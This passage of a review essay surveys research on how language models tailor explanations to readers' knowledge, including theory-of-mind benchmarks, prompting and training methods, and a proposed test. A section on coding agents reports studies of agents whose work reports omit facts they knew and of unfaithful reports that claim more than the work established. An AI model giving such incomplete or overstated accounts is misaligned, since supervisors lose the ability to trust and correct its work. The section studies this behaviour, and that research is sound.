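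Panigrahi and August then checked whether jargon, information and length rose at every step. They measured jargon as the percentage of words not on the Dale-Chall list of 3,000 familiar English words. For information, GPT-4.1 counted the separate facts, and length was the number of characters. The table shows the percentage of questions for which each measure rose at all four steps.

| | Jargon | Information | Length | All three |
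|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with thinking | 45.9 | 32.7 | 86.7 | 17.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.7 | 42.9 | 100.0 | 14.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.4 | 24.5 | 99.0 | 6.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 13.3 | 14.3 | 76.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 5.1 | 31.6 | 98.0 | 3.1 |

The scores look low partly because the standard is strict. Five versions can be ordered in 120 ways, and only one of those orders rises at every step. A model that ignored the labels would therefore succeed on a given measure for about 0.8% of questions. All five set-ups beat that on each individual measure, so the models do adapt to the label, though unreliably. Panigrahi and August describe a later score of 51% for information as close to chance, but 50% is the chance level for a single step, not for all four.

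Most of the failures were between the expert levels. The models used more jargon for the junior PhD student than for the college student on 88% to 100% of questions. At the last step, from postdoc to senior researcher, Claude with thinking increased jargon on 77% of questions and GPT-5.1 on only 28%. GPT-5.1 usually chose plainer words for the senior researcher than for the postdoc.

Models did better when the reader labels were further apart. With five readers ranging from a child to an expert, Claude with thinking used more jargon at every step for 80% of questions. Even then, no model raised all three measures at every step for more than 34% of questions.

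Using plainer words for a senior researcher than for a postdoc in the same field isn't necessarily a mistake, since the two know much the same vocabulary. The rule that every measure should rise from one level to the next comes from a slider that Panigrahi and August built for adjusting a chatbot's answers. Sixteen people tried it on unfamiliar scientific topics. As they moved it down, all of them wanted less jargon, 13 wanted less information and 12 wanted a shorter text. Ten said the levels should differ more. People moving a slider can reasonably expect each step to change the text, but a senior researcher may want a shorter text than a student does. The test therefore measures how well a model controls complexity, and is a weaker measure of whether any one version suits its reader.

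In *ELI-WHY*, Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing fit by asking people. They had GPT-4 answer 400 "why" questions, such as why leaves change colour, for readers with an elementary-school, high-school or graduate education. People who didn't know the intended level read each explanation as if they were teachers and chose the level it suited. The majority choice matched the intended level only about half the time, compared with a third for guessing. People judged most of the explanations suitable for high school.

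For comparison, the researchers picked web pages for 40 of the questions, using a forum for simple explanations at the lowest level and research papers at the highest. These matched the intended level 79% of the time. The comparison somewhat favours the web pages, because a research paper is easy to recognise, while the researchers had told GPT-4 to leave out greetings and ornamental words that might have given the level away. But GPT-4's explanations also did worse than the web pages, by about 20%, in a second study where people judged explanations by whether they learned something new and could connect it to what they already knew.

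The GPT-4 version in that study dates from June 2023, so we can't assume the 50% figure holds for current models. Newer studies measure other things. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) reports that naming the reader's role was enough to change the style of explanations for patients, clinicians and data scientists. This agrees with Panigrahi and August's finding that models distinguish very different audiences better than similar ones.

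Writing for experts may also make models less accurate. In *Are Today's LLMs Ready to Explain Well-Being Concepts?*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) had ten models explain 2,194 concepts to the general public and to experts. Two other models judged the explanations on a scale from 1 to 5. o4-mini's accuracy score fell from 4.73 for the public to 3.72 for experts, and DeepSeek-V3's fell from 4.72 to 3.41. But the judges compared each explanation with definitions from Wikipedia and a dictionary, so a correct expert definition could lose marks for differing from the everyday one. People also agreed with the judges less often about the explanations for experts.

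### Why readability formulas are weak evidence

Researchers often check whether a text suits its audience by using a readability formula. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) gives the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which estimates the US school grade a reader needs to have reached:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59.

"We're going with the short form" has six words and seven syllables, which gives a grade of 0.5. "We're going with the shorter survey, which leaves out question six" has eleven words and fifteen syllables, which gives 4.8. By this measure, the first sentence suits a child who has just started school, but Omar can't understand it. The second sentence is longer because it includes the information he missed.

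The Dale-Chall score has the same weakness. It counts words that aren't on a list of words familiar to fourth-grade pupils, and "short" and "form" are everyday words. Panigrahi and August's jargon measure uses the same list, so it would miss any ordinary word that a group uses in a special sense. It would also count a long word against a text even if the reader uses it every day.

Length can mislead in either direction. In one of Panigrahi and August's examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained the term "meta-reason" in simple language, which made the text longer even though it contained less jargon and less information.

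In the ELI-WHY study, readability scores for explanations at the three school levels overlapped heavily. The overlap alone doesn't show that the explanations were badly matched to their readers, since two texts can have equally long sentences and require very different knowledge. Human readers' judgements are stronger evidence. Readability formulas are still useful for catching a text that is hard for nearly everyone, such as one with sixty-word sentences.

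### Working out what an unstated reader knows

Most people who write to a chatbot don't state their level of expertise. In *ExPerT*, Park, Tark and Gong (2026) tried to infer it from the wording of a question and the rhythm of the typing. Forty students asked a chatbot 1,270 questions about chemistry, computer science and business, and rated their own expertise on each question from 1 (novice) to 5 (expert). GPT-4.1 then predicted the ratings after seeing ten of the same student's earlier questions with their ratings. The table shows the average error in points.

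| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Wording and typing | 0.40 |
| Wording only | 0.49 |
| Typing only | 0.79 |
| Best earlier method | 1.16 |
| Always answering "novice" | 0.95 |

The last row is calculated from the study's counts. Students called themselves novices for 651 of the 1,270 questions, so a program that always answered "novice" would have beaten every earlier method in the comparison. ExPerT still does much better than that, but some of its advantage may come from the ten labelled examples, because a student who has rated themselves a novice several times will probably do so again. Comparing ExPerT with a program that repeated each student's usual rating would show how much the new question adds.

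Data on how students typed helped when their wording was misleading. One student asked the chatbot to "tell me everything that you know about priority scheduling", a topic in computer science. From the wording alone, GPT-4.1 judged the student to be a novice asking for an overview. But the student had typed the technical terms quickly and without corrections, and when GPT-4.1 was also given that information, it correctly predicted "expert".

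Students also rated answers more highly when the model was given their level of expertise. Sixteen of them returned to rate answers from GPT-5.3. The average was 3.59 out of 5 when the model had no information about expertise, 4.01 when it had the student's own rating and 3.98 when it had ExPerT's prediction. These ratings measure satisfaction, so they don't show whether the students understood the answers correctly.

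Without labelled examples from the same person, a single question may give a model very little evidence of the user's expertise. Cao and Huang (2026), in *Clarify User Expertise*, had GPT-4o judge the expertise behind the same question five times. Agreement among its judgements was 0.41 on one set of questions and 0.31 on another, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They then let models ask about the user's knowledge before judging it. With an average of 1.2 of these clarifying questions, accuracy in conversations with people rose from about 20% to between 56% and 77%, depending on the model and the question set.

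The starting figure of 20% was almost guaranteed. The researchers assigned each participant one of five levels of expertise to play, but the opening questions came from exam-style datasets. The wording of those questions therefore didn't reflect the level, and a random guess would be right 20% of the time. In ExPerT, by contrast, students wrote their own questions. People who play a novice from a list of permitted concepts may also be easier to identify than real novices, who aren't always aware of the gaps in their knowledge.

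Both studies produce a general level, which corresponds roughly to knowledge in Wu and Cai's model. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) comes closer to the list of particular facts that a writer needs. It has a model read a user's messages and write statements about what that user does and doesn't know. The evidence includes the user's technical terms, claims of expertise, corrections of the chatbot and questions. For example, a user who points out that a clothing brand closed years ago evidently knows more about it than the chatbot. If Omar writes "I'll load the addresses tomorrow", the same method should produce the statement that he doesn't know about the postponement, whatever his expertise.

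A chatbot that imitates its user can seem to have understood them. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, measured this imitation in 16 open models from the Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. The models took over one speaker's part in everyday dialogues, film scripts and radio interviews, and the researchers compared their lines with the ones people had originally written or spoken. For length, the measure was

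similarity = 1 − |a − b| ÷ (a + b),

where a and b are the lengths of the new turn and the one before it. It equals 1 when the two turns are equally long.

Testing 16 models on three sets of dialogues gave 48 comparisons with people. The models matched the length of the previous turn significantly more closely than people had in 30 of these comparisons, and reused significantly more of its words in 38. Models trained to follow instructions, as chatbots are, generally imitated less, although they repeated names more often than people did.

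Matching someone's style doesn't require any idea of what they know. A model that only matched style would give a technical reply to a beginner who pasted a technical question from a website, and a casual one to an expert who typed five casual words. If Omar writes "All set for Thursday?", a reply that matches his length and wording might be "Not Thursday, Tuesday!", which corrects the date but omits the instruction to leave the addresses alone.

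People also reuse each other's words, partly because of what they believe about their partner. Wu and Cai describe an experiment in which speakers heard recordings presented as a native adult, a child or a non-native adult. Speakers reused the partner's words more when they thought they were talking to the child or the non-native adult. Researchers could test language models similarly by keeping the user's message the same and changing only what the model learns about the user, such as whether they attended the meeting. If the reply stays the same, the model is probably responding to the style alone.

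### Choosing what to tell someone who wasn't there

Coding agents, language models that write and run software on their own, provide a practical test of how well models choose what to tell a reader. An agent may work for an hour while its supervisor does something else, and the supervisor then reads a short report. The household agents that told their partners about the right cabinet too late could send only a few messages. Coding agents usually have no such limit, but their reports still leave out a great deal.

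*What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a reader can learn from such reports. An agent worked on 37 programming tasks and reported after investigating the problem, after changing the code, after running tests and after assessing the remaining risks. A model wrote 4,799 questions about what had happened, such as which attempts had failed. Another copy of the model then answered them using different sources.

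| Source | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The agent's reports | 52.0% |
| Everything displayed in the terminal | 73.6% |
| The full record of the work | 92.7% |

When the researchers asked the agent itself the questions, it answered 93.6% correctly, so it had the information but hadn't passed it on. In one task, the agent noticed that after users with a certain kind of account changed their password, they could get a server error on another device instead of being logged out. Its reports didn't describe this condition, and a supervisor who had never heard of the problem wouldn't have known to ask about it.

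A report can leave out facts a supervisor doesn't need, but the gap was nearly as large on a sample of questions that two models had both judged useful to a supervisor. Readers of the reports answered 55% of these correctly, and readers of the full record answered 91%.

Two people also examined 195 of the facts that readers had failed to recover. They estimated that the reports had mentioned 55% to 59% of such facts without explaining them well enough, and had left out 34% to 42% altogether. For example, one report referred to a "fake psql" test without saying that there were two test scripts or what each one did, which is the same mistake as writing "the short form" to Omar.

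Xu and colleagues then tried to repair reports that had mentioned something without explaining it. Another bare mention made no detectable difference, but adding evidence from the record raised recovery by 19 points compared with the bare mention. The 19-point estimate is optimistic because the added text was chosen with the correct answers in view. Tests of missing background should therefore check whether the reader can understand and use a fact, not just whether the message contains a keyword.

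Reports can also improve without getting longer. When a model with access to the full record rewrote the reports at about the same total length, recovery rose by 8 points. Directing the model towards the kinds of facts that reports usually omit brought no detectable further gain. However, all the readers in these experiments were models, and the 37 tasks weren't a random sample.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) studied 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents in their own projects. The agents' final reports mentioned about one in eleven of their actions. When a model tried to reconstruct the kinds of actions in a session using only the report, it recovered about a fifth of the log.

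A report can omit some of the agent's actions and still be good, because one that listed every file the agent opened would be tiresome to read. Those figures were also about the same whether or not the developer later had to correct the work, so counting omitted actions is a poor way to find out whether the reader learned what mattered. It is more worrying that reports resembled the agent's original plan more closely as the work departed from it, because a reader who already knew the plan would need to hear about those departures.

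A report can also mislead without inventing anything. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a gap between what an agent did and the broader outcome it claims. The paper recommends that reports state what the work has established and list the remaining checks separately. It also recommends that a correction name the claim it replaces, as "instead of this Thursday" does for Omar.

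These studies measure how much a report conveys to someone who has only the report. They don't compare readers with different knowledge, so an agent could do well by writing the same full report for everyone, including a reader who had watched the whole session.

### A test with two messages

A test of whether wording fits the reader needs at least two readers who know different things. The test below is an illustration and has no results. It starts from FANToM's conversation about Linda's golden retriever, which David hears and Kailey misses. In a detail invented for the test, Linda also tells the others, while Kailey is away, that the dog chews shoes unless he gets a long walk before breakfast.

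The model reads the whole conversation and writes two messages for Linda, one to Kailey and one to David, asking whether they could look after the dog on Saturday. The instructions don't say who was out of the room. Good messages might be:

- To Kailey: "I've got a new dog, a golden retriever. Could you look after him on Saturday? He chews shoes unless he gets a long walk before breakfast."
- To David: "Could you look after the dog on Saturday?"

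The tester scores how the messages handle the two facts Kailey missed: Linda has a golden retriever, and he needs the walk. Missing background is the share of these facts that the message to Kailey leaves out, and needless repetition is the share that the message to David explains again. Both messages must also contain the request and the day, because otherwise a blank message to David would get full marks.

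| How the model writes | Missing background (Kailey) | Needless repetition (David) |
|---|---|---|
| Suits each reader | 0% | 0% |
| Explains everything to both | 0% | 100% |
| Explains nothing to either | 100% | 0% |
| Confuses the two readers | 100% | 100% |

Subtracting the share of facts explained to David from the share explained to Kailey gives a single score for fit. The score is 100 points in the first row, 0 in the next two and −100 in the last. The two shares should still be reported separately, because missing background is usually the worse fault.

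The test includes the fact about the walk because explaining it takes a sentence, so the model has to decide whether each reader needs it. A model can mention the breed without considering who knew what: "Could you look after my golden retriever on Saturday?" tells Kailey the breed and hardly wastes David's time. So a passing mention of the breed should count as informing Kailey but not as needless repetition for David. Under that rule, a model that sends both readers the same message can score at most 50 points.

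David might welcome a reminder about the walk, since people forget things they have heard. Human readers could settle this. One group would read the whole conversation and then the message to David, and another would read only the parts Kailey heard and then the message to her. Each reader would say what was missing from the message and what they didn't need.

Quiz questions would show what Kailey's readers had learned. Soós, Jiang and Wu (2026), in *KnowledgeGain*, scored science news in this way, by asking readers the same questions before and after they read an article. If a is the share of correct answers before and b the share after, the normalised gain is

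g = (b − a) ÷ (1 − a).

Someone who goes from 20% to 80% has a gain of 0.75. Soós and colleagues compared readers' gains with ten automatic measures, including similarity to the original paper and ratings from a model acting as judge. None had a rank correlation with the gains above 0.30. The formula works for Kailey's message but not for David's, because David should already know all the answers. In his case a is 1, so the formula divides by zero. Measuring learning can't detect needless repetition, so the test has to score repetition separately.

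Models could stand in for some of the readers, but they tend to work out more than people do. When Soós and colleagues had a model answer the questions directly, it got far more right than people did and never said that it didn't know. A model playing Kailey might work out what "the dog" meant when a real Kailey would be puzzled. Testers should therefore check at least a sample of the messages with people.

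Each conversation also needs variants. In one, David would fetch the coffee and Kailey would stay, so that a model couldn't succeed by always treating Kailey as the uninformed one. In another, both would stay, and both messages should be short. In a separate session, the tester would ask whether Kailey knows that Linda has a dog. A model that answers "no" but writes to Kailey about "the dog" has failed to apply that information in its message. If it answers "yes", the error came before the writing, when it lost track of who was in the room.

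A last variant would make Kailey a vet. A model that relied on her general expertise might leave out the background, but Kailey still wouldn't know that Linda has a dog, because she was fetching coffee.

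## Improving how models track and use what a reader knows

The easiest way to make an assistant notice what a reader doesn't know is to change its prompt. If that isn't enough, developers can add software that records what each person knows, or train the model further. Researchers have tried all three methods, but they have mostly measured whether models get better at answering questions about other people, not at writing to them.

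### Prompts that take another person's perspective

According to simulation theory, people understand others by imagining themselves in their position and then asking what they would think there. *Think Twice* (Wilf, Lee and colleagues, 2023) turns this idea into a method called SimToM, which uses two separate prompts. The first contains the story and asks which events a named character knows about. The second contains only those events and the question. In the Sally-Anne story, the model should drop the sentence in which Anne moves the marble. The marble then stays in the basket in the second prompt, so the model no longer has to ignore the move when it answers.

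Wilf and colleagues tested SimToM on ToMi, which contains Sally-Anne stories built from templates, and on BigToM, which contains more natural stories that GPT-4 wrote. The table gives the percentage of false-belief questions answered correctly. Guessing would score 50%, but models sometimes declined to answer, which counted as wrong.

| | ToMi, plain | ToMi, step by step | ToMi, SimToM | BigToM, plain | BigToM, step by step | BigToM, SimToM |
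|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 25.5 | 74.3 | 87.8 | 89.0 | 93.3 | 92.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.3 | 34.0 | 81.0 | 41.0 | 56.3 | 70.5 |
| Llama-2-13B | 39.3 | 16.5 | 35.5 | 41.3 | 52.3 | 61.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 28.3 | 24.0 | 40.0 | 47.5 | 31.5 | 70.5 |

SimToM raised GPT-4's ToMi score by 62 points over the plain prompt. But step-by-step reasoning alone fixed most of GPT-4's errors, so the 13.5-point gain over step-by-step reasoning is a fairer estimate of what SimToM adds.

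The two prompts need to be separate. When Wilf and colleagues combined them, GPT-3.5 scored 58.8% on ToMi, lower than with no help, and often answered with the object's real location. Errors in the cutting step also limit the method. GPT-3.5 scored 96% on both sets when people did the cutting, but 85.5% on ToMi and 90.5% on BigToM when it did the cutting itself after seeing three correct examples.

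In ToMi and BigToM, a narrator reports everything, so taking a character's perspective only means removing information. Wilf and colleagues also tried SimToM on 30 questions about real-life situations, such as a blogger wondering why someone hadn't replied to a message. GPT-3.5 had to guess what the other person knew and wanted. Some guesses were sensible, but others rested on premises that weren't in the text. An assistant that doesn't know which messages Omar has read since Monday could similarly make up what he knows.

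SimToM has also helped some newer models less. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* applied it to three open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. Scores on HI-TOM and OpenToM, a benchmark of longer stories about moved objects, changed by −1.9 to +5.6 points.

Shinoda and colleagues wanted a method that would also work when nobody leaves the room, as in ToMATO. Their software writes the first words of the model's answer, such as "Let's put ourselves in Nina's shoes", and the model continues from there. This technique is called prefilling. These are Llama-3-70B's ToMATO scores with and without the "shoes" opening, in percent:

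| | First-order, plain | First-order, "shoes" | False beliefs, plain | False beliefs, "shoes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 81.7 | 82.2 | 60.6 | 62.6 |
| Intention | 85.3 | 86.9 | 57.1 | 61.2 |
| Desire | 85.9 | 87.4 | 67.3 | 70.9 |
| Emotion | 80.5 | 82.4 | 70.1 | 78.0 |
| Knowledge | 73.5 | 76.7 | 58.4 | 62.1 |
| Average | 81.4 | 83.1 | 62.7 | 67.0 |

Every score rose, most of all for false beliefs about emotions. But Llama-3-70B also wrote ToMATO's conversations and correct answers, so its results may not carry over to other models. Much of the gain on false beliefs seems to come from reasoning before answering, whatever the perspective, because opening with "Let's think step-by-step" instead averaged 65.9% on them, only about a point lower. For the smaller Llama-3-8B, the "shoes" opening raised the first-order average from 54.9% to 67.5%, while the step-by-step opening raised it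 to 64.0%. The step-by-step opening was slightly better on false beliefs.

The method depends heavily on exact wording. When the opening said "others' shoes" instead of naming the character, Llama-3-8B's ToMATO score fell from 62.8% to 29.4%, barely above guessing. The method also requires prefilling, which OpenAI's models did not allow. When Shinoda and colleagues put the sentence in GPT-4o mini's prompt instead, the model's average score on false beliefs fell slightly, from 62.0% to 60.7%.

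A simpler prompt reminds the model of what a character knows. Such reminders had helped larger models on SimpleToM, and *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* found that they also helped smaller ones, to varying degrees. With a reminder, Llama-3.1-8B's score for predicting behaviour rose from 28.9% to 63.2%, but its score for judging whether the behaviour was reasonable rose only from 26.2% to 34.0%. Showing the model a related question with the correct answer worked about as well for predictions (66.0%) but lowered the score for judgements to 14.0%. Adding worked examples to a prompt can therefore weaken abilities that the examples weren't meant to change, so those abilities are worth testing too.

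### Keeping a record of who knows what

With prompting alone, the model itself has to keep track of who saw what. Sclar, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind*, used a separate program, SymbolicToM, to do this. It reads a story one sentence at a time and stores it as graphs, in which points represent people, objects and places, and links between them represent facts, such as "the celery is in the basket". One graph records what is true, another, B_Bob, records what Bob believes, and B_Bob,Alice records what Bob thinks Alice believes.

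After each sentence, the program updates the graph of true facts and finds the set of witnesses, W, which in these stories means everyone in the room. It updates a belief graph B_p₁…pₘ only if everyone named in it was a witness:

p₁, …, pₘ ∈ W.

Suppose Alice puts celery in a basket and leaves, and Bob moves it to a box. Only Bob sees the move, so B_Bob changes to "box", while B_Alice and B_Bob,Alice remain "basket". To find out where Bob thinks Alice will look, the program gives the language model only the story sentences that B_Bob,Alice is based on, along with the question "Where is the celery?"

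With SymbolicToM, a version of GPT-3 gained 38 points on ToMi and averaged 92%. The method also improved scores when Sclar and colleagues changed the structure of the stories. It raised GPT-4's score from 58% to 100% on stories that combined two false-belief episodes, and from 62% to 100% on stories with three active characters. A version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on ToMi scored 98.5% on the original questions but no more than 68% on any of the altered sets.

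The program makes more mistakes when sentences are worded less predictably, because it has to extract each fact correctly and identify which older fact the new one replaces. The number of graphs also grows quickly, to as many as nᵐ for n people and beliefs nested m deep, so five people need up to 25 graphs at the second order and 125 at the third. Chen and colleagues point out that the graphs may lose earlier beliefs once a character learns something new. The rule for witnesses assumes that people know who else was paying attention, so the program couldn't represent Nina's mistaken belief that Omar knew the new date.

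Conversations are harder to turn into graphs than template stories. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions to Beliefs*, therefore used a simpler record that only lists who heard each remark. They took this conversation from FANToM:

| What happens | Who hears it | Kept in Gianna's version? |
|---|---|---|
| Gianna says she has to change for a meeting, and leaves | Gianna, Sara, Javier | Yes |
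| Sara asks Javier whether he has tried training Bruno | Sara, Javier | No |
| Javier says he has, and that it was hard at times but rewarding | Sara, Javier | No |
| Gianna returns and says that pets strengthen the bond | Gianna, Sara, Javier | Yes |
| Sara says it is special that pets trust us enough to learn from us | Gianna, Sara, Javier | Yes |

A tester can find out whether Gianna knows that Javier has trained Bruno by deleting the two remarks she missed and giving the model the rest. The remaining text doesn't include that fact, so the answer is no. Sara and Javier both heard Gianna leave, so each should expect her not to know. If Sara now said "Javier found it rewarding", Gianna wouldn't know what "it" was. But Sara's last remark might lead Gianna to guess that the others had been discussing training, and a record of who heard what doesn't include such guesses.

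Jung and colleagues used these records to test separately whether models can work out who heard each remark and whether they can work out what people believe as a result. Eight models identified the right listeners for 92.6% of remarks on average, yet giving models a correct record barely improved their answers about beliefs. A method called PercepToM did help. The model labels each remark with who heard it, a simple program deletes the remarks the character missed, and the model answers from what is left. The table shows all scores, in percent, for facts that somebody missed.

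| | Plain | Step by step | Correct record, nothing deleted | PercepToM | Deletion based on the correct record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.7 | 24.1 | 0.6 | 56.6 | 57.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.7 | 7.9 | 2.8 | 30.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.6 | 4.6 | 2.0 | 14.7 | 16.1 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 6.6 | 5.8 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 1.5 | 0.7 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3.9 |

GPT-4o made little use of a correct record when the text still included the remarks Gianna had missed. Jung and colleagues attribute this to weak inhibitory control, a difficulty ignoring irrelevant information that resembles the curse of knowledge in people. The models' own labels were nearly as useful as correct ones, so better labelling would bring little improvement. Deletion also hurt performance on facts that everybody had heard, where GPT-4o scored 11.7 with PercepToM and 15.3 with step-by-step reasoning.

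Fuller records are harder for models to write. *OmniToM* had models list every belief that mattered to a story's social situation. The best model had an F1 score of 61.6%, and performance dropped when models had to decide which facts each person knew. Some of the shortfall may come from models disagreeing with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wrote the reference lists, about which beliefs matter. A list of who received which information is therefore a safer start for a writing assistant than a full account of everyone's beliefs.

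Models may struggle to reason about people's mental states even when given a correct account of them. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* gave three small models tables of the characters' actual beliefs, emotions, intentions and actions in each scene of DynToM. Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 35.7% to 42.2%, Llama-3.1-8B's from 19.7% to 22.0%, and GPT-oss-20B's from 13.0% to 14.5%. The models still had trouble working out how and why the mental states had changed.

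### Training on harder stories

Training could make such help unnecessary, but fine-tuned models often learn the patterns in their training stories instead of learning to track beliefs. Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, tried to prevent this by generating more varied and difficult stories. Their system, ExploreToM, builds plots from actions such as entering a room, moving an object or telling someone a fact in private. A character can also watch secretly or get distracted without the others noticing, which SymbolicToM's rule for witnesses doesn't allow. A program tracks what each character knows and produces the questions and answers, so they don't depend on a language model's judgement.

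ExploreToM looks for hard plots with a method called A* search. It gives each unfinished story s the score

f(s) = g(s) + α(1 − c(s)),

where g(s) is the share of questions about the story that the target model answers correctly. The term c(s) is the share of randomly sampled continuations that meet the tester's requirements, such as a certain number of characters, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. The search favours stories with low scores, which confuse the model and are likely to end up meeting the requirements. A language model can then turn the finished plot into natural prose.

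On the hardest kinds of plot, GPT-4o answered 9% of first-order questions correctly and Llama-3.1-70B answered none. The search was designed to find stories that each model would get wrong, so these figures don't estimate how often the models fail on ordinary stories. On plots with private small talk, GPT-4o scored up to 77%.

Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on ExploreToM's stories raised its ToMi score by 27 points. The fine-tuned model also did well on ExploreToM stories that were more complex than those it had trained on. Sclar and colleagues found that, for the training to work, the stories had to require tracking beliefs, not just objects. The gain on ToMi is limited evidence of a general ability, because ToMi's stories are about people entering and leaving rooms and moving objects, and ExploreToM's stories include all of these actions.

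### Reinforcement learning and new kinds of test

Fine-tuning trains a model on correct answers, while reinforcement learning rewards it for good answers of its own. Reinforcement learning has worked well for mathematics and programming, and *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (Sarangi and Salam, 2025) tested whether it also works for theory of mind. Lu and colleagues (2025) had already reported improvements, but it was unclear how far these extended to new tests.

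Sarangi and Salam trained Qwen2.5-7B on every combination of HI-TOM, FANToM and ExploreToM, with 900 examples from each. The model wrote out its reasoning before each answer. It received 1 point if the final answer was correct and another 0.1 for using the required format.

Scores rose sharply on the kinds of question used in training. After training on FANToM's two-option belief questions, the model answered 91.5% of new ones correctly, up from 27.0% with step-by-step reasoning alone. But on FANToM's list questions, which also depend on who heard what, the best of the seven trained versions scored 45.9%, compared with 43.0% before training. On OpenToM, which none of the versions had trained on, scores ranged from 56.9% to 61.8%, compared with 59.2% before training. The version trained on ExploreToM dropped from 27.0% to 14.5% on FANToM's belief questions.

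Sarangi and Salam concluded that the model trained on HI-TOM's first-, second- and third-order questions had learned statistical patterns in the dataset rather than a general skill. It scored 73.3%, 77.5% and 86.7% on those orders and 94.2% on fourth-order questions, which it had not been trained on, although more deeply nested questions should be harder. Their conclusion fits the shortcuts that You and colleagues found in HI-TOM's fourth-order questions.

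Sarangi and Salam trained only one small model, and a larger model or more varied training might generalise better. Their results mainly show that generalisation needs careful testing, so anyone who trains a model on theory-of-mind questions should keep at least one question format and one whole benchmark out of the training data.

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* tested a more temporary kind of training. Before each question, the method adjusted a small set of added weights using related questions with known answers, and it reset them afterward. On SimpleToM, this added only 1.3 to 5.5 points to the gains from a reminder. The method also needs correct answers to related questions, which a writing assistant wouldn't normally have about Omar.

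### From answering questions to writing messages

Researchers tested SimToM, the "shoes" opening, the reminders, SymbolicToM, PercepToM, ExploreToM's fine-tuning, and Sarangi and Salam's reinforcement learning only on questions about other people. None of these gains shows directly that a model would write a better message.

The lists reduced leaks in role-play and office tasks, which is some evidence that related methods can improve what a model says, but they help it withhold information rather than explain it. Results for actions are less encouraging, since predicting a partner's next move usually made household agents do worse.

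Deletion alone won't produce a useful message to Omar, but it could help an assistant to work out what he believes first. The following procedure is a suggestion and has no test results behind it:

1. The software deletes everything Omar missed, and the model lists what he believes about the survey from the rest.
2. The model then reads the whole transcript and lists the facts he lacks or has wrong that affect his work.
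3. It writes the message from both lists.
4. A program flags every name or phrase in the draft that appears only in the part he missed.

In step 1, the model should find that Omar expects the survey on Thursday. In step 2, it should find that the survey now goes out on Tuesday and that he shouldn't load the addresses on Wednesday. Step 4 would flag both "the short form" and "question 6", so someone would still have to check whether the message explains each phrase.

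A tester could have the model write the two messages about Linda's dog, to Kailey and David, with an ordinary prompt, with a record the model had made itself, and with a correct record. If only the correct record led the model to include more of the background Kailey needs, the model would need help working out who heard what. If even the correct record made no difference, the model would need help using that information. A fourth prompt, as long as those with a record but without one, would show whether the extra instructions alone had improved the messages.
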